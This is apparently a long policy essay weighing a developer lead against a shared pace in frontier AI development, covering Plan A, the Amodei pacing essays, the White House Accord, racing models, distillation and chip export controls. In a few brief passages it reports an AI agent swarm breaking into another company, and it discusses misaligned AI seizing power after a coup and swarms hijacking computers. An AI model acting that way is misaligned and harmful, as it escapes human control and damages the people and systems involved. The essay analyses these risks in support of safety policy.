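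Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, so by their estimate even a perfect lead could reduce that risk by less than 10 percentage points. They also think regulation could prevent much of the harm from racing among Western companies. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that merging those companies' work into one project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A merged project would be closer to the government than a single company far ahead would be, but neither would have a comparable Western rival to check it.

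A human attempt to seize power could lead to an AI takeover, so the two risks can't simply be added up. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to carry it out, with few people in a position to control it, and that misaligned AI could then easily take power for itself. If that is right, a long lead held by someone who wanted to seize power would also raise the risk of AI takeover, however much time it left for safety work.

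## The case for a shared pace instead of a lead

If developers slow down together, none of them has to be far ahead to get time for safety work. People who favor pacing often accept much of the two previous arguments. They want the extra years but don't want one company to control them. They also point out that no company is now ahead by more than a matter of months, so none has a lead of several years to use.

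The most ambitious proposal is an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence by a decade. Companies and governments took much smaller steps in 2026, and the one document that six large American companies signed contains nothing about speed.

### Plan A

The fullest version of the idea is *AI 2040*, a long scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

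Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author had a small part in the project, explains how the deal comes about. After a series of alarming new models in the late 2020s, the American government becomes convinced that it has lost control of events. Its analysts keep warning that if America slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. So the president proposes a joint regulatory regime, and China accepts.

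The deal has four principles. The first is to buy time by banning very fast progress driven by automated AI research. The second is openness, with developers publishing their research. The third is to spread capability across several companies and countries so that nobody gets far ahead. The fourth is to keep progress reversible so that governments can back away from a step that turns out to be dangerous. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which each country can take its time because it no longer has to fear that the other is cutting corners. The article presents openness as a way for everyone to learn which lines of research are frightening and stop pursuing them.

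Under the deal, each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. There would be no global regulator. The deal would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain.

Plan A would make a lead of several years almost impossible, since followers could read the leader's research. It would also give governments authority over how fast companies go but not over the companies' systems, which falls well short of a transfer of control. One reader who commented on the announcement doubted that this arrangement would last, arguing that a government that believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make a deal with China over it would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. The reader added that American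 law already offers ways to take companies over. The argument seems plausible to campaigning politicians who copy their rivals' positions, and who find a takeover easier to explain than a verification regime.

Some people think Plan A allows too much. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the same two countries, that would halt dangerous capability work. It would restrict the scale of training runs and some kinds of research, but people could keep using today's safe AI applications.

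### From an open letter to a two-week wait

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by Willison's later count. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

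The letter asked for American support for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for coordination later, not to slow down now. The letter's reasoning was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same view among company heads.

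A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing the frontier more exactly, as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability gets built in a given jurisdiction. Setting a pace therefore requires somebody to specify the level and somebody to measure it, neither of which is easy.

By September OpenAI had paused part of its frontier development after its swarm of agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

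Amodei's September essay drew on the same incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps. First, every company would host outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do and as some banks do with their supervisors, because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

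His second essay, on November 30, outlined a law. Its most direct limit on speed is a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait could get longer over time.

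In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer of a 14-day wait for each new model almost too small to discuss. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down when he ought to stop. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Six of the longer waits Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, about the "extra year or two" he hopes for. Both totals are probably too high, because the previous model can continue doing research while the new one is held back.

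### The White House Accord

Between the two essays, on September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

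Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including their skill at hacking and their knowledge of biological and chemical threats. It also promises that an internal team will make sure these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will check them again, and an independent board committee will oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

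The accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits, and lets each company go as fast as it likes. No Chinese company signed it. The text suggests that turning the steps into law over time might make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Amodei was kinder, and noted that the accord supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

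### Why laboratories race in Gan's model

Whether audits without a speed limit would slow anyone down depends partly on incentives. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) with a model of three competing laboratories. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field.

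Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The risk of catastrophe is always present and comes both from the models in use at a given capability and from training stronger ones whose properties are still unknown. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both risks. A year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been, so a laboratory that goes slowly reaches each dangerous stage better prepared.

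A laboratory's expected payoff is the product of three things: the chance that no catastrophe happens, a discount for waiting, and the value of the company plus its chance of winning a large commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three companies. The prize usually goes to whoever finishes early. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a laboratory one year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time.

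Suppose all three laboratories are racing, and one considers taking an extra month. If all three took it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%, which raises everyone's chance of survival by roughly 8.3%. One laboratory acting alone produces a third of that gain, or 2.8%. It also loses 0.25% by waiting and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. The gain and the loss cancel out, so it doesn't slow down. Under a rule that binds all three, their odds of winning stay the same, and each loses only the 0.25%. The laboratories would gladly accept that month and many more.

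In general, Gan finds that a racing laboratory slows down only while the benefit of a month's delay by everyone is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly an early finish improves the odds, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule the threshold is just r, which is 33 times lower.

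| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
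| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk is lower still, at 4.1%, if the laboratories follow a common rule and also increase safety research fivefold, to 25% of computing power. If they make the same increase but keep racing, the risk is 53.6%.

The prize for finishing early and the shared danger make each other worse. If early finishers got no advantage, the risk would fall to 12%, even if each laboratory still ignored most of the danger it caused the others. If each laboratory fully accounted for the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. Gan attributes about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule to the prize, averaging over the order in which the two forces are removed.

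One careful laboratory lowers the total risk by only 18 percentage points, compared with 69 under a rule for everyone. When it drops to the common-rule share, its rivals ease off only from 50% to 35%, because each already has better odds with one competitor out of the way. A voluntary pledge by all three laboratories would do no better for long, since each would gain by breaking it.

The model's results for the accord are also discouraging, because the accord leaves the reward for speed unchanged. If audits pushed every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the laboratories would race harder and put all the rest into capability research. The risk would still fall from 75% to 53.6%, a worthwhile reduction of 21 points and a larger one than a single laboratory's restraint would achieve.

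Openness does much better. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up and endanger them all. In the model, the laboratories then slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. This gives some support to the second principle of Plan A, though Gan warns that real publication comes with delays, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also read what is published.

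Gan's formula gives no reason to prefer a shared pace to a monopoly. With only one laboratory, N is 1, the second term disappears, and the threshold is r, exactly as under a common rule, so a developer with no rivals would go just as slowly. The case for a shared pace over a monopoly has to rest on the danger of giving one developer so much power, which the model doesn't include. Spreading capability over more companies, as Plan A does, would raise the risk in the model if the common rule failed. With four laboratories, the racers put 95% of their computing power into research, and the risk reaches 81%.

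### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took his assumptions of 18 months, 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that real companies race because of the prize. It calculates what would happen under different rules if they did, and Gan says the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

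Some of the results hold under quite different assumptions. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, a common rule still cuts that risk to 3.8%. If the takeoff takes 36 months at racing speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and the risk is about 4%. But if racing carries a 25% risk, the prize accounts for less than half of the gap.

The most important assumption is that time makes people safer. Gan set the rate of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, again following the AI Futures Project's judgment. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would only mean more months of exposure to dangerous AI, and nobody in Gan's model would want to slow down, with or without a rule. The 6% therefore also depends on researchers knowing what to do with extra years.

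The common rule is also far more drastic than anything Amodei has proposed. At 0.06% of computing power, capability research nearly stops. The takeoff ends after 69 months only because computing power in the model doubles every six months throughout, growing about 2,900-fold. Companies seem unlikely to keep buying chips at that rate while a rule keeps them from using the chips for research. The 30-month version, with a risk of 47%, is much closer to what people are discussing.

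### Cheating

If AI developers agree to go slowly, anyone who secretly goes faster gains an advantage. Plan A's supporters reply, according to Rodriguez and Cox, that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centers that countries can declare and inspect. On this view, a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. The first verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and checking would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

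Whether a secret project could overtake the open laboratories depends on how slowly they go. Suppose it had 1% of the three laboratories' combined computing power and used all of it for capability research. Gan's equations imply that if its supply of chips grew as fast as theirs, it would finish in about 37 months, well ahead of laboratories keeping to the 69-month rule. It would need nearly eleven years if its supply didn't grow. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the flow of new chips at least as closely as the existing data centers.

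Open defection may be harder to deal with. By the same equations, a laboratory that abandoned the agreement three years into the common rule and put half its computing power into research would finish in about three months, because it would have 64 times as many chips as at the start. The other parties would have those three months to notice and respond. A limit on the growth of computing power would give them more time, and any agreement meant to last would probably need one.

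### China's consent

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks verification is the easier half of the problem. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should be ahead when the slowdown ends. Plan A offers China access to research and time to catch up, which would make it attractive in Beijing and unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

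I don't see a complete answer to this in Plan A.

In the scenario, both governments come to want a deal mainly because a series of AI models frightens them. The reader who commented on the announcement pointed out that this requires politicians to see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem, which few of them do now. China's hostile response to Amodei's September essay suggests it would also be hostile to an offer of the second kind.

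American developers could instead slow down together without China, using up part of the national lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as three bills in Congress on chips and chipmaking equipment. Gan's figures give a rough idea of the benefit. A common rule that delays the takeoff by no more than a year removes 28 percentage points, compared with 69 for a rule with no limit on the delay. The American lead is nearer seven months than twelve, so the benefit would probably be smaller, and the rest would require China to take part.

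### Who gains from a common pace

A rule that slows everyone equally keeps everyone in the same order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for such a rule while his company was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous and that regulation can change it, but objects to letting the industry police itself. One reason Amodei's September essay gives for pacing is that developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which gives Karpf some support.

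Agreeing on a shared pace might also break antitrust law. Competitors normally break it when they agree to produce less, and a joint limit on research can look similar. Gan notes that American authorities weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. He thinks the law could treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

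In Amodei's defense, the law he outlines would burden Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they follow the law. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would more likely ask for the opposite. Altman and Musk also responded favorably to the September essay although their companies were behind, which counts against the simplest version of the objection.

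The objection is much weaker against Plan A, which would require Anthropic to publish the research that keeps it ahead. Amodei's five principles don't include that requirement. He may have a good reason for leaving it out, since without a deal anything Anthropic published would also reach Chinese laboratories.

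## The case that no developer will stay years ahead

People who hope a careful developer would use a long lead well and people who fear a powerful one would abuse it both assume that a developer could get years ahead. Skeptics doubt this because followers have stayed close so far with much less money. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet on Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

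A rough calculation shows how small that gap is. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 19 months to reach the leader's present scale, and would be that far behind if scale were all that mattered. Better algorithms explain part of the difference between this estimate and the actual gap, since they get more out of each chip and so shorten the delay caused by having a tenth of the computing power. Much of the rest is probably because catching up is cheaper than going first.

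Epoch AI considers three ways for a poorer developer to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and using the leader's models to train its own. Only invention can take it past the leader. A method that helps both developers equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, so the gap narrows only if the follower benefits more.

### Distillation

A follower that distills a stronger model can train on its answers, and can also ask it to write practice problems or grade the weaker model's attempts at them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's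 campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Distillation needs fairly little data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. From what it calls patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer match broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. If the saving is fourfold, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold, or about eight months at the growth rate above. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire also puts China six to eight months behind. The match is partly luck, because "several times" could mean three or six, but distillation could plausibly account for much of the missing year.

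Distillation has limits, though. Much smaller models can't absorb everything a large one can do. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere. To get strong reasoning across many kinds of task, a developer probably still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that takes chips. A leader could also prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it private.

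How much distillation has contributed to China's progress is disputed. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), said in a joint advisory that it was at the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The review showed that distillation is now routine in Chinese industry, but not how much it has helped Chinese developers catch up. Some projects were small, such as one in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to train an Alibaba model further. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

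Another of those factors is efficient use of computing power. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes an analyst who credits Chinese laboratories with making attention, the step that identifies which pieces of text are relevant to one another, about ten times less complex to compute. He thinks they found the method because they were short of chips. If he is right about the method's importance, an American leader that stopped all distillation would gain less than Washington hopes.

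### Other ways to catch up

An open-weight release gives leaders as well as followers a recent model to start from. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. The large American laboratories also read published research, so Epoch AI doubts that it favors poorer developers much. Developers could also stop releasing open models. Alibaba and Meta have both shown signs of moving toward closed models, and Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories in general are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

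Knowing that a breakthrough is possible is sometimes enough to let rivals repeat it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success leads others to put great effort into matching it. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Several laboratories had their own within months, some using several times less computing power. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. A leader can prevent this effect only by hiding the achievement. But followers still have to work out the method and then train a model, which might take another three months, and the leader continues to make progress in the meantime.

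Employees who change jobs take unpublished methods with them. Moves between American companies are probably a bigger threat to a long lead than moves to Chinese developers. The American companies offer similar pay, and they have enough chips to use the methods a recruit brings from the leader. Job changes don't obviously help Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

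Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way for a follower to catch up. In the earlier made-up example, the leader gains 7 points a month and is 56 points ahead of a follower gaining 4. Stolen weights would immediately cut that gap to zero. If both developers then continued at their old speeds, the gap would grow by 3 points a month and return to its former size in about 19 months. A single theft would not end the lead for good, but a theft every year would keep it below 36 points, or about five months by the backward-looking measure. The follower might also use the stolen model to speed up its research, and the gap would then reopen more slowly. Stolen methods would help less at first but could permanently raise the follower's speed.

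The skeptics' argument depends mostly on the length of these delays. If everything a leader learned reached its followers after six months, its knowledge could never be more than six months ahead of theirs, no matter how fast it made discoveries. This would be true even if the followers never overtook the leader. Epoch AI doubts that followers can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and in April it expected the gap between the United States and China not to narrow much for two or three years.

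### How an advantage in chips could compound

People who think a long lead is possible reply that the record so far comes from a period when the leaders' advantage in computing power was fairly stable and people did nearly all the research. Both conditions may be changing.

Epoch AI points out that developers use most of their computing power for experiments rather than the final training of the models they release. A company with more chips can test more ideas and check whether those that work in a small model still work in a large one. The better algorithms it finds make its chips more productive, so it can run still more experiments. Anthropic describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute". Some discoveries also favor large developers directly. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves proportionally more computing power in larger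 training runs.

Some historical evidence suggests that developers with more chips find improvements faster. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, developed the modern Transformer-based language model, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models. But a company with enormous training runs loses more when an experiment fails, so it may stick to familiar methods. DeepSeek had less to lose and took more risks. Epoch AI considers both points and still expects the richer laboratories to find improvements faster, partly because they can hire the best people.

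Automated AI research would strengthen the loop. A company with the best model and the most chips can run the largest number of capable AI researchers, and its rivals can't hire them away. Its lead in capability could then grow even if its lead in chips stayed the same. In April Epoch AI thought the gains from automated research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. By August Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, so the change may be coming quickly.

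However, the leader gets the full benefit only while it keeps the model to itself. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their own research. Once a company sells its best model for AI research, its rivals can use it too, though those with fewer chips can run fewer copies if they have to run it themselves.

### Export controls

American limits on chip exports are the main reason to expect China's disadvantage to grow. Anthropic puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It cites only "an analysis" of the two companies' roadmaps, but the figures match a calculation published in December 2025 by McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations.

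McGuire multiplied the planned performance of each company's chips by an estimate of how many it would make. The 4% and 2% are based on assumptions chosen to favor Huawei, that it will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. With half as many chips, which is still at the high end of public estimates for 2025, the figures fall to under 3% and then 1%. Huawei's chips are also less powerful. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the roadmaps imply they will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. One reason for the gap is that export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

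These are forecasts by a supporter of export controls, and they compare two companies' output, not two countries' computing power. Other Chinese firms, including Alibaba, also make AI chips. More importantly, Chinese developers use many American chips, which some smuggle in and others rent in data centers abroad. Anthropic itself cites a study in which America ends up with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens the rules. That is a large advantage, but much smaller than the fiftyfold one the 2% figure might suggest.

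At the growth rate McGuire reports, an elevenfold advantage would give a lead of about 20 months if distillation stopped and algorithms gave neither side an edge, which is within the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. If distillation still saved Chinese developers a factor of four, the lead would be only about eight and a half months. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that Anthropic's target depends on both keeping chips from Chinese developers and stopping distillation.

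Washington has started trying to do both. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports to foreign data centers that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had estimated that such data centers could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia has also stopped shipping its H200 chips to China, and Tencent's president expects delays in training the company's next models. By the same arithmetic, losing a third of its computing power would set a developer back three or four months, which would hurt Chinese developers but would not by itself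 extend a lead of months to several years.

Tight controls may also do less over time. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues for selling China good chips, though not the best, so that Chinese firms have less reason to develop their own. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, found China pushing harder for self-reliance after the November rule. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, with few results at the frontier. That seems right for the next two or three years, but the 2030s are less certain. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow China's efforts.

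### What a lead of years would require

A developer could extend its lead from months to years only if it kept its models and methods secret, had far more computing power than any rival, and got strong returns from automated research. Governments would also have to refrain from stopping it or helping its rivals catch up.

In late 2026 the United States has an advantage over China in computing power, and it is probably growing. The leading American companies have no such advantage over one another, and export controls don't create one. If two companies have similar chips, a six-month lead would tend to stay at six months, even if AI did all the research and nothing leaked.

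The leader might stay ahead by earning more money from its better model and buying more chips than its rivals could afford. But it has to sell the model to earn that money, and others can then distill it or use it for their own research. A company that keeps its best model private protects its methods but gives up much of the income that would pay for a larger lead. Investors might replace that income for a while if they believed in a model that nobody outside the company could use.

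Companies can keep their advances only partly secret. They hold back their strongest models for weeks or months, which delays distillation, but they have not stopped resellers from passing on access to the models they release. Any American researcher who knows a valuable method can also take a job with a competitor. To maintain a three-year lead, a company would have to keep its methods secret for three years, even as researchers who know them leave.

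Nobody knows yet how strong the returns to automated research will be. AI is clearly doing more of the research, but a developer's lead grows only if the extra research speeds up discovery more than the increasing difficulty of finding new results slows it down, and if rivals with fewer chips can't get similar results a little later. The returns to automated research are the condition most likely to change soon, so skeptics who rely on the record of the past few years may prove wrong.

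The American government is already trying to lengthen the country's lead over China, and the Chinese government is trying to shorten it. A company that was visibly pulling years ahead could expect far more attention from both, and the American government showed in June that it could take Anthropic's best models offline with an export order. But a government could also create the long lead that the market has not. If the American government merged the country's leading laboratories into one project, that project would hold the entire national lead, and its nearest rival would be a Chinese developer with perhaps a tenth of the chips.

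## Does being ahead make a developer more careful?

People who favor a long lead expect the leader to become more careful, whether it got ahead alone or with a government's help. A leader can probably take more precautions without being overtaken than a developer in a close race can, but it is harder to say whether it would take them. Game theorists have examined both questions with mathematical models, and two researchers have run an online experiment on the second. Some evidence also comes from 2026, when Anthropic held back one model, delayed another, and improved its models about twice as fast as before.

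### What a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest account of how a lead lets a developer take more precautions. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance that the AI causes a disaster.

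A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, as long as somebody succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s. To finish first, the follower has to go below the leader's safety level by more than Δ, so the most it can get by winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The follower gains nothing by cutting corners as long as

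s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.25, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it is 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. At that level the follower's expected payoff is 0.25 whether it undercuts the leader or not. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level of just under 0.35, and it would prefer the resulting payoff of just under 0.35 to the 0.3 it gets by losing. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to choose complete safety.

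| Lead | Risk at enmity 0.25 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still tie with a follower that took none. How many months that is depends on how long the precautions take. If complete safety delayed a project by two years, a lead of 0.25 would be six months, and teams with an enmity of 0.5 would need a lead of a year to remove the risk. If Astral Codex Ten is right that the measures safety advocates now ask for would take up only 1% or 2% of the race, almost any lead would be long enough for them.

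A close race can leave both teams worse off than if the leader had kept to complete safety and lost. With a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is only 0.1, so its expected payoff is also 0.1. If it had kept to complete safety, the follower would have won with a safety level just under 0.95, and the leader's expected payoff would have been about 0.475. But once the follower settles on that level, the leader can win by reducing its own safety slightly, and then the follower cuts a little more. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which small reductions can end in a very high risk.

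The formula treats enmity as fixed, though a long lead might increase it. A rival that expects the winner to dominate everyone would probably become more averse to losing as the lead grew. If the lead and the enmity both doubled, the leader would be no more careful than before. In the table, a lead of 0.25 at an enmity of 0.5 carries the same risk as a lead of 0.5 at an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and any of these could improve safety as much as a longer lead would.

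The leader in the model also knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. A company that thought the danger was small would stop adding precautions sooner, however far ahead it was. So Δ/e is an upper limit on the leader's level of safety, and a real company might well choose a lower one.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own, or only their own, or everyone's. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, so a high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

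| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger here is always lowest when teams don't know where they or their rivals stand. Each team then assumes it is as likely to win as any other. A small cut in safety improves its chances only slightly, and it bears the extra danger every time it wins. When all the teams' positions are known, two teams that are nearly level know that a small cut will decide the race. A team with a big lead can be fully cautious, but it can't be more than completely safe, so its caution doesn't make up for the added danger in close races.

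The ranking of the other two situations varies. With low enmity and a low µ, teams that know only their own capability run the greatest risk, because a weak team cuts corners without knowing whether its rival is weak too. Adding more teams generally increases the risk. The best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead.

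These results would be a reason not to publish exact rankings of developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might sometimes keep what they know secret, but warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust. However, each team in their model makes a single choice and never learns what the others chose. Companies can watch one another and change their plans, which can make information much more useful.

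### Pausing until safety catches up

Amodei's September call for pacing prompted the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) to ask when companies interested only in profit would slow down without being forced to. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two companies that can each change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a steady speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger while the most capable system is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time, and the danger tends to grow as the system gets further above the threshold.

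During a pause, the system that already exists remains dangerous until people learn how to make systems that capable safe.

In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing profile", a company that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety catches up first, the leader moves forward again at the same rate as safety. If the rival catches up first and safety is not too far behind, both companies pause and then advance at that rate.

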